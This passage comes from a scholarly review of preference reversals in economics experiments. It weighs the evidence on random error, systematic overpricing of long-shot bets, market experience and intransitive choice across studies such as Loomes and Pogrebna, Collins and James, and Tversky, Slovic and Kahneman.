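The ranking screen showed six lotteries and the pricing screen showed one, but the difference in eye movements remained when the researchers counted only movements within a single box, which should depend less on the layout. They also cite a 2012 study by Rubaltelli and colleagues, in which people either priced gambles or rated their attractiveness from −5 to 5. Both tasks required a number, but people looked more at the prizes than at the probabilities only when they were pricing. Zhou, Li and Liu (2021), in *Visual attention and time preference reversals*, found that the share of time people spend looking at the amount also differs between choosing and bidding for delayed rewards, so the shift is not limited to lotteries.

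It is less clear that looking at the prize causes the high prices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compared the students' prices with certainty equivalents estimated from earlier choices, and found that students overpriced long shots by €4.41 on average and safe bets by €1.18. Each additional look at a long shot's prize was associated with 3.4 cents more overpricing. At about nine looks per lottery, that comes to 30 cents, or 7% of the average overpricing of long shots. Students may give the prize more weight without looking at it more often, or the number of looks may be a poor measure of attention. The euro amounts are also uncertain, because the students' pay depended only on which of two lotteries they priced higher, so they had no incentive to get the level of their prices right.

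Eye movements also provide some evidence for noise. *Using Eye-Tracking Techniques to Understand the Role of Attention on Choice* predicted that attention would matter more in the harder task, where people have more room for mistakes. Participants answered more consistently when they looked more during pricing, but not when they looked more during choosing.

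## Separate error rates estimated from the same people

Berg and colleagues fitted a model with independent errors to the pooled data from experiments with real payment. They estimated that people chose the wrong bet 33% of the time and priced the bets in the wrong order 9% of the time. Both estimates came from a single round of answers. Asking the same people the same questions again gives a more direct estimate.

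### What a repeated question can show

Schmidt (2012), in *Entscheidungsverhalten unter Risiko*, gives an example of why one round is not enough. A hundred people make two related choices, and expected utility implies that anyone who prefers the first option in one choice also prefers it in the other. Fifty-one people take the first option both times, 15 take the second both times, 23 take the first and then the second, and 11 do the opposite. These counts would result if everyone obeyed expected utility but people erred in 10% of the first choices and 30% of the second. The same counts would also result if 17% truly violated the theory and people erred in 15% of both choices. The same problem arises if the second answer is a ranking by price.

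Now suppose each person faces the same choice twice and errs each time with an independent probability *e*. She switches if she errs exactly once, which has a probability of 2*e*(1 − *e*) whichever option she prefers. Her preference therefore drops out, and the switching rate *s* gives the error rate:

*e* = ½[1 − √(1 − 2*s*)].

A switching rate of 15% implies an error rate of 8%, and 30% implies 18%. If some people err more than others, the average error rate can be higher than the formula gives, but it cannot exceed the switching rate as long as nobody errs more than half the time. An average error rate of 33% therefore requires a switching rate of at least 33%, or 44% if everyone errs equally often.

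People usually switch less than that. Loomes and colleagues wrote that switching rates of 15–30% were not uncommon. Schmidt used repeated choices to estimate error rates in 20 tests of expected utility and related theories, and the estimates ranged from 2% to 22%.

Shi and colleagues asked 175 students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot nine times, with other questions in between, and 87 of them chose the same bet every time. If each student had a 33% chance of error on every choice, fewer than 3% would be expected to do so. Even if the other 88 had picked at random every time, the average error rate would be only 25%, unless some of the 87 made the same mistake nine times. These students saw only one pair of bets, so the results are only roughly comparable with the pooled studies, but nothing in their choices suggests that a third were mistakes.

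Repetition also shows whether an anomaly depends on unstable answers. Schmidt describes an experiment at York in which 24 people made the same 28 choices between lotteries on each of three days. The choices formed 28 tests of expected utility. Participants violated the theory 45% of the time on average in tests where their answers changed from day to day, but only 12% of the time where their answers stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if noise caused many of the violations.

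Repetition cannot detect a mistake that a person makes the same way each time. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 20%, someone would make the same wrong choice on all three days less than 1% of the time. But mistakes often have causes that persist. A seller who wrongly believes that a higher asking price brings a higher payment will ask too much every time, and her consistent answers will look like a preference. People may also remember their first answer and simply repeat it, which hides noise. Spreading the questions over several days helps with memory but not with persistent misunderstandings.

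### Mostly errors in pricing

Schmidt and Hey applied this method to preference reversals. Their participants chose between lotteries on three occasions and stated selling and buying prices on two others. Schmidt and Hey extended earlier error models and classified a considerable fraction of the reversals as pricing errors, while choice errors played a minor role.

This contradicts the fit to the pooled data, which attributed nearly all standard reversals to mistaken choices of the safe bet. The Chinese students' answers support Schmidt and Hey. Based on each student's first choice, 42.9% made a standard reversal and 4.6% a nonstandard one. Based on the bet each student chose most often in nine attempts, the figures were 38.6% and 2.8%. If mistaken choices had caused most of the standard reversals, using the majority choice should have removed far more of them.

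Schmidt and Hey also ruled out scale compatibility as a significant sole explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results give a separate reason to doubt that it could explain everything. Buying and selling prices are both in money, so compatibility alone should distort them equally, but in their experiments sellers overpriced long shots and buyers did not. Compatibility could still be part of the explanation.

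A pricing error in Schmidt and Hey's classification need not be random. It is a case where the prices contradict the preference that the model attributes to the person, so the classification alone doesn't show how much of the phenomenon random error explains. Suppose two people choose the safe bet on every occasion and always price it at $7. One prices the long shot at $11 both times, and the other prices it at $11 the first time and $5 the second. Both make a standard reversal on the first occasion, and both reversals look like pricing errors. But only the second person has shown any randomness, and the first may consistently overprice long shots.

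To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask for the same kind of price more than once. Asking for a selling price and a buying price for the same bet is not enough, because these are different questions and their answers can differ even without noise.

Random errors can be asymmetric too, as Braga's example of random pricing shows, so an excess of standard reversals does not prove that pricing errors are systematic. Someone who priced at random would name any price from zero to the top prize, while someone with a fixed markup would give about the same price every time. Medians of repeated prices, which Loomes and Pogrebna examine, are therefore more informative here than a count of errors.

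Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, estimated noise and bias separately for choices, buying prices, selling prices and certainty equivalents. Their results suggest that economists might do better to rely on choices, even though choices appear to be a relatively inefficient way to learn about preferences. This advice makes sense if the other methods are biased, because asking more questions reduces noise but not bias.

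### One level of noise for every task

Collins and James asked whether one set of preferences and one level of noise could explain all of a person's decisions. Each of their 60 participants made 65 valuations and 25 choices, and was paid according to one of these decisions, drawn at random. They used both the ordinary selling procedure and a reversed version, in which the participant owned a sum of money and stated the lowest chance of winning a prize for which she would give up the money. The computer then drew a chance at random, and if it was higher than hers, she exchanged the money for a lottery with the drawn chance of winning the prize.

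They fitted Blavatskyy's model to each participant, with one parameter for attitude to risk and one for noise. The model derives the distribution of a person's prices from her choice probabilities. The table shows predicted and actual reversals as percentages of all comparisons.

| What participants stated | Standard, predicted | Standard, observed | Nonstandard, predicted | Nonstandard, observed |
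|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of money as good as a bet | 20.6 | 45.0 | 20.3 | 2.7 |
| A chance of $80 as good as a bet | 15.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| A chance of $12 or $40 as good as a sum of money | 22.9 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| A chance of $12 or $40 as good as a chance of $80 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 36.8 | 32.7 |

For the last two rows, Collins and James built the bets from participants' own answers, so each pair could produce only one kind of reversal. Therefore, only the first two rows test for an imbalance.

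With money prices, the model predicts nearly the right number of reversals (41%, against 48% observed) but gets their direction badly wrong. This failure is particularly bad because the money prices were among the data used to fit the model. The answers about a chance of $80 were not used to fit it, which makes the close match in the second row more impressive. But that match is partly luck, because errors for different pairs offset each other. For a 70% chance of $42 and a 25% chance of $70, for example, the model predicted 15% nonstandard reversals and 35% occurred. In that task, 34% of answers also violated dominance, which the model does not allow.

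The fitted model produces fewer than half of the standard reversals (first row), and adding noise would not correct this because the model already has too much noise in the money prices. For pairs of bets that differed only in their odds, it predicts that people will price the worse bet higher in about 29% of comparisons on average, but they did so in only 18%.

The individual estimates in Collins and James's *Supplement to “Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals”* (2015) show why. One participant made a standard reversal in all five pairs. The table shows the model's estimates for this person from each task alone and from all three together. A positive risk parameter means risk aversion. The last column converts the noise parameter into the chance of choosing the better of two options when the better one adds twice as much utility as the other to what the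 two have in common.

| Answers used | Risk parameter | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Money prices | −0.28 | 94% |
| Probability answers | 0.62 | 97% |
| Choices | 0.60 | 99% |
| All three | 0.34 | 79% |

This person's answers are fairly orderly within each task, but the money prices imply a taste for risk and the other answers imply risk aversion. A model that allows only one attitude to risk has to treat this conflict as noise, so the participant looks much more erratic than in any single task. The same happened with three of the other six participants who reversed in all five pairs.

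All seven made only standard reversals. If the noise favored neither bet, so that a person was as likely to price the safe bet higher as to choose it, the chance of a standard reversal in each pair would be at most one quarter. At most about one person in a thousand would then make five in a row.

Collins and James also split the sample by the fitted noise parameter. Among the less noisy half, 37% of comparisons were standard reversals and 1% were nonstandard, where the model predicted 18% and 19%. Among the noisier half, the figures were 53% and 7%, with predictions of 23% and 22%. Noisier participants made more reversals of both kinds. But the gap between the two kinds was already 37 percentage points among the less noisy half, and those participants should have come closest to balance if noise were causing it. (Since the joint fit turns some bias into noise, the split is not a clean measure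 of randomness.)

Obvious mistakes do not predict reversals either. Collins and James counted how often each person priced a worse bet above a better one, and how often they made plain errors such as pricing a sure $12 at some other sum. The two counts had a correlation of 0.26. Neither was correlated with the number of reversals a person made with money prices, although each person had only five chances to reverse. Money prices produced the most reversals, yet participants valued a worse option above a better one less often with money prices than with either of the two probability tasks that allowed this comparison.

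Some of the noise does seem to come from the person. In the separate fits for each task, people's noise parameters correlated at 0.64 between money prices and probability answers, at 0.38 between money prices and choices, and at 0.35 between probability answers and choices. For the risk parameter, the correlations were −0.16, −0.03 and −0.06. Imprecise estimation weakens the correlations for both parameters, so it cannot easily explain why only the noise parameters correlated positively across tasks. This fits poorly with an error model, which assumes that the tasks share a core preference.

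Collins and James conclude that answering in money produces the large excess of standard reversals, and that stochastic choice produces the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues similarly attribute reversals to both noise and overpricing. The evidence for the effect of noise is stronger than the evidence for the effect of answering in money, because Blavatskyy's model has no term for the response mode. Collins and James attribute to the response mode whatever the model fails to explain when people answer in money.

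They also do not treat the probability answers as the correct ones. If the pie charts drew attention to the odds in choices, the two kinds of answer may agree only because they share a bias, so fewer reversals would not mean more accurate answers.

### Deliberate randomness

So far, an inconsistent answer has counted as a mistake about a preference the person has. Shi and colleagues tested whether people sometimes vary their answers because they have no clear preference. Students could pay 0.10 yuan to choose between a bet and a sure sum, or let a computer pick for free. In another part of the experiment, a chance of winning 100 yuan replaced the sure sum.

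Of the 175 students, 78% let the computer pick at least once, and 65% did so at least twice in the same task. When choosing between a bet and a sum of money, they let the computer pick over a range of sums that averaged 1.35 yuan wide for the safe bet and 4.74 yuan wide for the long shot.

Saving the 0.10 yuan fee does not alone explain why students randomized over such wide ranges. A student who slightly prefers one option already has a 50% chance of getting it from the computer, so paying the fee is worthwhile once that option is worth more than 0.20 yuan extra to her. If she knew exactly what a bet was worth to her and cared only about the money, she would therefore randomize over a range of at most 0.40 yuan, but the average ranges are much wider. Students who said they were unsure over a wider range of sums also tended to randomize over a wider range, with correlations of about 0.3.

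The formula for *e* assumes that one of the two options is the right answer for the person. If she would willingly let a coin toss decide, choosing the safe bet today and the long shot tomorrow is not a mistake on either day, even though the formula would give her an error rate of 50%. A reversal may not misreport her preferences either. Repetition measures how much answers vary, and calling all of that variation error presupposes a definite core preference.

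Deliberate randomizing does not explain all of the inconsistency, however. Of the 88 students who switched between the bets during the nine repetitions, 60 had ranges for the two bets that did not overlap, so by their own answers they valued one bet above the other. They may have made mistakes, or their preferences may have changed without their noticing.

It also does not explain the direction of reversals. Shi and colleagues inferred certainty equivalents from separate series of choices between each bet and sure sums, this time without the option to randomize. Students whose ranges overlapped should have been the most likely to reverse in either direction. These 56 students made 28 standard reversals and no nonstandard ones. The other 119 students made 47 standard and 8 nonstandard reversals.

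The simulations had the same problem. When both tasks shared one pattern of randomness, reversals occurred in 10–26% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 47.5% in the experiment. Standard reversals were about one to three times as common as nonstandard ones, compared with more than nine times in the experiment. Using a separate pattern for each task raised the reversal rate to 40–43%, but standard reversals were still only about four times as common as nonstandard ones.

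The certainty equivalents that fell outside the students' own ranges also tended to be above them. For the long shot, 36 students had a certainty equivalent above the range of sums over which they let the computer pick, and 8 had one below it. For the safe bet, the numbers were 6 and 4. Uncertainty about the long shot's value could explain why so many certainty equivalents fell outside the range, but not why most of those were too high.

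## Whether reversals disappear when answers are repeated and averaged

If a person's prices for a bet scatter evenly around what it is worth to her, the median of many prices will be close to that worth. Someone who picks the wrong bet one time in five will usually pick the right one in most of eight attempts. Reversals caused by this kind of noise should therefore become rare when an experimenter compares typical prices with typical choices, as Loomes and Pogrebna did.

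### Values inferred from choices

They needed a value for each bet that did not depend on pricing. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to choose between a bet and a sure sum, then repeats the question with larger and larger sums. The person always takes the bet when the sum is small enough and never takes it when the sum is large enough. The bet's choice-implied value is the sum in between at which the person takes the bet half the time.

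In the first experiment, participants chose between each bet and nine sums from £4 to £12, four times per sum, with other questions in between. If someone took the bet *B* times out of 36, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated its value as

£3.50 + £0.25 × *B*.

Someone who always takes the bet against £7 or less, and never against £8 or more, takes it 16 times and so values it at £7.50. Someone who wavers at every sum from £6 to £10 might also take it 16 times and get the same estimate. (The count matches the halfway point exactly only if she wavers about as much above that point as below it.)

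These values also show whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if anyone who picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also picks X over Z at least half the time. Suppose a person's choice-implied values are £8 for the long shot and £7 for the safe bet. She usually picks the long shot over £7.50, and £7.50 over the safe bet, so weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick the long shot over the safe bet at least half the time. Offering her only £6 or only £9 could not reveal a violation, because she would usually pick either bet over £6, and £9 over either bet. The experiment therefore covered a wide range of sums.

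The 101 participants faced a safe bet with a 70% chance of £15 and a long shot with a 30% chance of £40. Each participant also chose directly between the two bets eight times, and the safe bet was picked 83% of the time. Only ten people picked one bet more often when the values implied by their other choices ranked the other bet higher. Nine of the ten showed the standard reversal, picking the safe bet more often but valuing the long shot more highly. That imbalance is unlikely to be chance, but the two values never differed by more than £1.50 in these ten cases.

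### The same people choosing and pricing

In the second experiment, 184 participants also priced the bets directly. One bet was an 80% chance of £12 (expected value £9.60) and the other a 25% chance of £50 (expected value £12.50). Participants again chose repeatedly between each bet and a series of sure sums, and eight times between the two bets. Between these choices, they priced each bet four times.

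Loomes and Pogrebna tried to make pricing feel like choosing. The instructions did not mention prices, buying or selling. Participants moved a slider, which always started at zero, to find two sums 10p apart. They were to stop when they preferred the bet to the lower sum and the higher sum to the bet. The experiment used the usual Becker-DeGroot-Marschak payment rule.

The table compares each person's majority choice between the bets with the values from the two methods. The value for direct prices is the median of the four prices.

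| | Values inferred from choices | Median direct prices |
|---|---|---|
| **People making a standard reversal** | 12 | 117 |
| **People making a nonstandard reversal** | 1 | 1 |
| **People who value the safe bet more** | 123 (67%) | 25 (14%) |
| **People who value the long shot more** | 46 (25%) | 156 (85%) |
| **Mean value of the safe bet** | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| **Mean value of the long shot** | £6.55 | £18.32 |

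With median prices, nonstandard reversals almost disappeared, as expected if they are random slips, but standard reversals remained common. They made up 64% of the sample, a higher share than in any of the classic experiments, although those experiments used different bets.

Mistaken choices cannot explain this. Of the 117 people who made a standard reversal, 102 picked the safe bet all eight times. Suppose someone truly prefers the long shot but chooses wrongly one time in three, the error rate Berg and colleagues estimated from pooled data. If her errors are independent, she would pick the safe bet eight times in a row about once in 6,500 attempts. Yet 85 people, nearly half the sample, picked the safe bet every time and still made a strong reversal, with a median price for the long shot above £12. Their reversals remain when both their choices and their prices are averaged.

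Sixteen people followed a fixed rule when pricing. Seven always gave the expected value, one always gave £10, and eight always gave extreme values, such as the top prize. Excluding all sixteen still leaves at least 101 standard reversals.

The values implied by choices are capped because the largest sure sum in this experiment was £11. When choosing between £11 and the long shot, participants still took the long shot 14.8% of the time, so some of them probably valued it at more than the method can measure. But even if all of those choices reflected a value of £50, the mean for the long shot would rise only to about £12, well below the mean price of £18.32.

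### What noise alone would predict

Someone with the average choice-implied values prefers the safe bet by £8.18 − £6.55 = £1.63. The four prices that a person gave for the same bet had a median standard deviation of £0.58 for the safe bet and £2.89 for the long shot. If her prices vary this much around her choice-implied values, and the errors are normal and independent, then for one price of each bet

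Pr(safe bet priced higher) = Φ(1.63 / √(0.58² + 2.89²)) = Φ(0.55) ≈ 71%.

Only 14% of people actually priced the safe bet higher.

This calculation compares a single imaginary person with a whole sample. She has average values and median amounts of noise, whereas a quarter of the people in the real sample valued the long shot more even in their choices. Her 71% is also for one pair of prices, while the 14% comes from medians of four prices. The median of four normal errors has a standard deviation about 55% as large as that of a single error, so the prediction for her medians is higher, about 84%.

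Allowing for differences between people lowers the predicted share who price the safe bet higher. Loomes and Pogrebna report how many participants fell into each range of differences between the two choice-implied values. Applying the same noise to medians in each range, with the smallest possible difference for the two open-ended ranges, gives a prediction of about two thirds of the sample. The spreads also varied between people, and using the mean spreads (£0.88 and £4.32) instead lowers the representative person's probability from 71% to 64%. Symmetric noise of any size could not bring her probability below 50%, because she prefers the safe bet.

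The calculation assumes that noise is centered on the value implied by a person's choices, so it does not rule out careless pricing. But someone who priced the long shot at random between zero and £50 would give prices with a standard deviation of about £14, five times the typical figure in the experiment. Most participants were fairly sure of prices that contradicted their choices.

Noise that pulls prices toward a default could shift their median without making them this erratic. Suppose again that people judge a price as a fraction of the top prize, with a default of one half. To turn a choice-implied value of £6.55 for the long shot into a price of £18.32, they would have to give the default a weight of 64% and their own impression 36%. The same weights would lower the price of the safe bet from £8.18 to £6.79, but the average price was £8.87. A search that starts halfway between the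 prizes, as in an example by Johnson and Busemeyer, would also make the price of the safe bet too low. Loomes and Pogrebna suggest that starting from the top prize would fit the averages better, which makes the explanation more like Lichtenstein and Slovic's anchoring.

### Two consistent ways of answering

If choices and prices come from the same core preference, people who value a bet more than others do when choosing should also price it higher than others do, even if everyone's prices are too high. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this with rank correlations. Participants in the second experiment had also priced both bets from the first, so the comparison covers two pairs of bets.

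| Measures compared across people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct prices of the two long shots | 0.915 |
| Direct prices of the two safe bets | 0.846 |
| Direct price and choice-implied value of the safe bet | 0.308 |
| Direct price and choice-implied value of the long shot | 0.165 |
| Gap between long-shot and safe-bet prices, in one pair and the other | 0.889 |
| Gap between the two direct prices and gap between the two choice-implied values | 0.005 |

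People who priced one long shot far above its safe bet nearly always did the same in the other pair. Yet the difference between a person's prices for the long shot and the safe bet did not predict the difference between the values implied by her choices. Measurement error is part of the reason, since the choice-implied values come from a limited number of choices and have a ceiling. But measurement error is unlikely to reduce a strong correlation to zero, especially when those values predict so well which bet people choose.

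The correlations also fit poorly with Johnson and Busemeyer's search model and with a simple version of anchoring. If pricing works like a series of choices, as in the search model, people who value the long shot most in their choices should tend to stop their search at the highest prices. The correlation is positive, as predicted, but only 0.165. If people instead start from the top prize and each makes the same fraction of the needed reduction for every bet, those who overprice long shots should also overprice safe bets. But the correlation between people's prices for the two bets in a pair was only 0.282 in one pair and 0.405 in the other.

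Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and pricing involve different mental processes, each fairly consistent, though they have no model of the pricing process. They treat neither choices nor prices as the true preference. They use choices as the reference point only because most theories of decision are about choices between two options, and by an "overvalued" bet they mean only one whose price is higher than the value implied by people's choices.

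That caution seems right, since a stable misunderstanding of the payment rule would also produce consistent prices. Loomes and Pogrebna think that only a few participants misunderstood the rule, because the prices were so coherent. However, coherent prices are better evidence against confusion that changes from question to question than against a stable misunderstanding. Averaging cannot remove a stable misunderstanding, though feedback might.

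### Repeated markets

In a repeated market, a trader learns after each round what the price was and whether she bought or sold. Economists who believe that people have stable preferences have often expected this experience to help. In *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, Braga and Starmer (2005) discuss the view that anomalies such as preference reversals are errors in stated preferences and do not contradict standard theory. On this view, people discover what they want through practice and feedback.

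To eliminate standard reversals, a market would mostly have to correct systematic errors, which remain when repeated answers are averaged. If market experience did make these reversals disappear, it would show that people have a core preference but at first misreport it systematically. That would support the view that people have stable preferences, but not the view that random error explains the original reversals.

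In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people price bets in a repeated second-price auction. The imbalance between standard and nonstandard reversals shrank over the rounds, and the total number of reversals also fell, though by less. Participants who set prices individually under the usual selling procedure gave similar results to the auction in the first round but not in the fifth, which suggests that the auction mattered more than practice in naming prices. Practice alone may still have some effect, since in a 1971 experiment by Harold Lindman, which Braga reviews, prices agreed better with choices by the sixth time people went through the tasks.

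Standard reversals and the opposite kind were also about equally common in the second-price auction that Braga ran with Starmer. Together they still made up 36% of comparisons, not much less than the 43% in the other auction, where standard reversals dominated. If participants had been discovering their preferences, both kinds should have become less common.

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes other experiments that punished inconsistency directly. Chu and Chu (1990) made participants whose choices and prices conflicted go through a cycle of trades that lost them money each time. The participants soon stopped making reversals, even with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that this consistency carried over to hypothetical questions, and that the main change was lower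 prices for long shots.

These results are the best evidence that people can come to see such prices as mistakes. But participants may instead have learned a cruder rule, to avoid setting high prices for long shots. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after such training, people also tended to value other low-probability lotteries less, outside any preference reversal task. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary markets rarely take a consumer's money so obviously.

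### Corrected errors or borrowed prices

The second-price auction could also reduce the imbalance if traders simply moved their asks toward the last market price, without learning anything about their own preferences. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping. Suppose five people ask £4, £5, £7, £9 and £12 for a long shot. The second-lowest ask, £5, becomes the market price. If everyone then moves halfway toward it, the new asks are £4.50, £5, £6, £7 and £8.50, and the median falls from £7 to £6. For a safe bet, the asks might run from £3 to £3.80 in steps of 20p. Moving halfway toward the second-lowest ask lowers that median by only 10p, from £3.40 to £3.30. Because asks for long shots fall more than asks for safe bets, standard reversals become less common. In Grether and Cox's experiment, asks did follow earlier market prices.

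The alternative explanation is market discipline, in which traders correct errors that have cost them money. A seller who asks too much loses out only when the market price falls between what the bet is worth to her and her ask, because she then misses a sale she would have wanted. If most people ask too much, this happens often in a second-price auction, where nearly everyone keeps the bet. It happens less often in Braga and Starmer's second-to-last-price auction, where nearly everyone sells. The contrast between the two auctions therefore fits both explanations.

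Loomes and colleagues separated the two explanations by setting the market price at the median ask. In the example above, the price would be £7, and the median ask would stay the same if every trader moved halfway toward that price. Shaping can bring other traders' prices closer to the median but cannot move the median itself, whereas traders should still correct their prices after costly mistakes.

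In one experiment, 175 students took part in groups of five or seven. The safe bet was an 81% chance of £4, and the long shot was a 19% chance of £18. Each group went through six rounds of buying and six of selling for each bet, and afterwards every student chose once between the two bets.

| | Standard, round 1 | Nonstandard, round 1 | Standard, round 6 | Nonstandard, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
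| **Selling prices** | 49 | 10 | 42 | 19 |
| **Buying prices** | 39 | 10 | 41 | 12 |

With selling prices, the imbalance shrank but remained large, and the total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61. With buying prices, almost nothing changed. Market discipline should work best on traders whose prices are close to the market price, because they should learn from market prices what the bets are worth to them. In the sixth round, 58 students asked for sums close to the market price for both bets, and they still made 17 standard and 5 nonstandard reversals.

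The students did respond to the market in other ways. The mean gap between asking and buying prices for the long shot fell from £1.46 to £0.53. Among the traders who set the market price, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This may explain some of the fall in standard reversals with selling prices, because sellers lowered their asking prices most for the long shot. Loomes and colleagues suggest that experience teaches people not to bargain in an auction, but gives them no reason to change how they work out the value of a bet. Nobody played a bet until the end of the session, so a student unsure what a bet was worth could not tell from a price alone whether she had made a mistake.

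Because each student chose between the bets only once, the experiment cannot show whether mistaken choices contributed to the reversals. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeating the choice would have reduced reversals, because people in other experiments became more cautious as they made more choices. Here, more caution would have meant more choices of the safe bet and probably more standard reversals. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it, and 99 of the 175 students chose the long shot, so they were not particularly cautious.

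It is less clear that people copy market prices when the imbalance does shrink. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, found that traders adjusted their bids toward earlier prices even though the design gave them no reason to think those prices were relevant to their own values. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little support for price following in two preference reversal experiments, and strong support for the idea that people lower their bids after a bad result in the market.

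Lowering a price after each disappointment can look like error correction for a while, because it brings the price closer to a person's choices if she began by asking too much for a long shot. But she might keep lowering her price after it matches what the bet is worth to her, whereas someone correcting a mistake would stop there. In the experiments by Braga and colleagues, a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual preference reversals, and further experience produced the opposite anomaly.

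## Overpricing, underpricing or intransitive choice

A standard reversal combines one choice with two prices, and any of the three answers could be mistaken. All three could also be correct, if the person's preferences are intransitive. Asking her to choose between each bet and a sure sum helps identify the source of the conflict.

### A sure sum between the two prices

Suppose someone chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40, but prices the safe bet at $7 and the long shot at $11. An experimenter then offers her a choice between each bet and a sure $9. If both prices are right, she should take the $9 over the safe bet, and the long shot over the $9. Her answers can come out in four ways:

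| Safe bet or $9? | Long shot or $9? | Ranking implied by all three choices | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $9 | $9, safe bet, long shot | She overpriced the long shot |
| Safe bet | Long shot | Safe bet, long shot, $9 | She underpriced the safe bet |
| Safe bet | $9 | Safe bet, $9, long shot | She did both |
| $9 | Long shot | None | Her choices form a cycle |

In the top row, she asks $11 for the long shot but chooses $9 over it. In the next row, she prices the safe bet at $7 but chooses it over $9. In the bottom row, her choices agree with both prices, but her preferences are intransitive because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $9, and $9 to the safe bet.

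Here too, "overpriced" means only that a price is too high to fit the person's choices. The method works only when the sure sum lies between the two prices.

### What Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) used this method with a sure sum fixed in advance for each pair of bets. They also replaced the usual selling procedure, because Karni and Safra had shown in 1987 that it can produce misleading prices if people violate the independence axiom. In Karni and Safra's example, which Braga describes, a person with a single transitive ranking values the safe bet at $3.07 and the long shot at $3.04, but does best under the selling procedure by asking $3.43 and $4.33, so she appears to reverse her preference.

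Tversky and colleagues instead told participants that a random device would decide whether they played the bet they had chosen from a pair or the bet they had priced higher. Someone who reverses therefore has an even chance of playing either bet. A person who violates independence might like that mixture, but both kinds of reversal lead to it, so she has no reason to favor the standard kind. Even so, 45% of responses were standard reversals and only 4% were nonstandard. Most participants answered for imaginary stakes, but the results were similar in a control group whose members knew that 15% of them would play for real stakes.

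In about half of the standard reversals, the sure sum lay between the two prices. These 620 cases divided as follows:

| Diagnosis | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Overpriced long shot | 65.5% |
| Underpriced safe bet | 6.1% |
| Both | 18.4% |
| Cycle in choices | 10.0% |

A second experiment, which used hypothetical delayed payments instead of bets, had similar results. People often chose the smaller, earlier payment but put a higher price on the larger, later one, mostly because they overpriced the later one. Tversky and colleagues concluded that intransitive preferences account for only a small share of reversals.

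Loomes and Pogrebna object that the payment scheme rewards only the order of the prices. Someone who prefers the long shot loses nothing by pricing the bets at $8 and $80 instead of $8 and $9, so it is risky to conclude from her prices that she overvalues anything. This weakens the diagnosis of mispricing but doesn't explain the reversals, because anyone with a clear preference still has a reason to put the prices in the right order. The payment scheme also cannot hide a cycle in the cases that Tversky and colleagues classified, since a cycle depends only on the three choices. The underpricing of safe bets is less secure, because Loomes and Pogrebna, who did reward accurate prices, found both bets overpriced on average.

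Their other objection is that a single preset sure sum can miss the range in which a person's preferences are intransitive, which is why they used many sums themselves. Suppose someone picks the safe bet over the long shot, although her choices against sure sums imply that the safe bet is worth $7 to her and the long shot $8. If she also overprices the long shot at $11, and the experimenter offers $9, she takes the $9 over either bet and counts as someone who only overpriced the long shot.

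The 10% may therefore understate how many people have intransitive preferences. But if intransitivity were the whole explanation, prices would be accurate and any sum between them would fall within the critical range, so every classified case would be a cycle. A more serious gap is that Tversky and colleagues could not classify half of the reversals. Reversals with a small price difference are the most likely to be unclassified, and intransitive preferences may explain these better than reversals with a large price difference.

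### Values found through choices

Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce (1990) avoided preset sums by searching for each person's own value for a bet through a series of choices between the bet and a sure sum. They adjusted the sum in response to the answers. If someone takes the bet over $8, for example, the next sum is higher, and if she takes the $8, it is lower. The sum gets closer to the one at which she switches. When these values replace stated prices, reversals should largely disappear if they come from pricing, but remain if they come from intransitive choices.

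The results mostly supported the pricing explanation. In the first experiment, inconsistencies were less common than with stated prices, but standard inconsistencies still outnumbered nonstandard ones for two of the four pairs of bets. A second experiment concealed the search better, and the imbalance seemed to weaken further, but 21 participants were too few to show that it had disappeared.

Concealment matters because people who notice what the questions are for may settle on a price and answer accordingly. Braga describes a 1999 study by Fischer and colleagues that shows how much difference concealment can make. Participants compared two jobs, one with a higher salary and the other with longer holidays. Some chose between them, some stated the salary that would make the jobs equally attractive, and some made a series of choices that converged on that salary.

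| Method | Share preferring the higher salary |
|---|---|
| Direct choice | 48% |
| Series of choices with the purpose hidden | 52% |
| Series of choices with the purpose clear | 34% |
| Stated salary | 36% |

When participants could see the purpose, their choices resembled stated values. The imbalance that remained in Bostic and colleagues' first experiment may therefore be partly a pricing effect rather than evidence of intransitive preferences. However, the job decisions were hypothetical, and nobody knows how many of Bostic and colleagues' participants noticed the search.

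### Cycles without any prices

The most direct way to look for intransitive preferences is to leave prices out altogether. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, gave 200 people choices from sets of three options. In one set, a numbered ticket determined the prize:

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
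| **Long shot** | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| **Safe bet** | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| **Sure sum** | £4 | £4 | £4 |

They were testing regret theory, in which people compare two options ticket by ticket and care disproportionately about large differences. Getting £4 when one could have had £18, for example, counts for more than the differences between £18 and £8 and between £8 and £4 combined.

For example, suppose £*x* has a value of *x*^0.8, and a difference of *D* between two values counts as *D*^1.5. Multiplying each option's advantages by their probabilities and adding them up gives these comparisons:

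- The safe bet beats the long shot by 3.64 to 3.17.
- The sure sum beats the safe bet by 2.11 to 2.02.
- The long shot beats the sure sum by 5.64 to 3.69.

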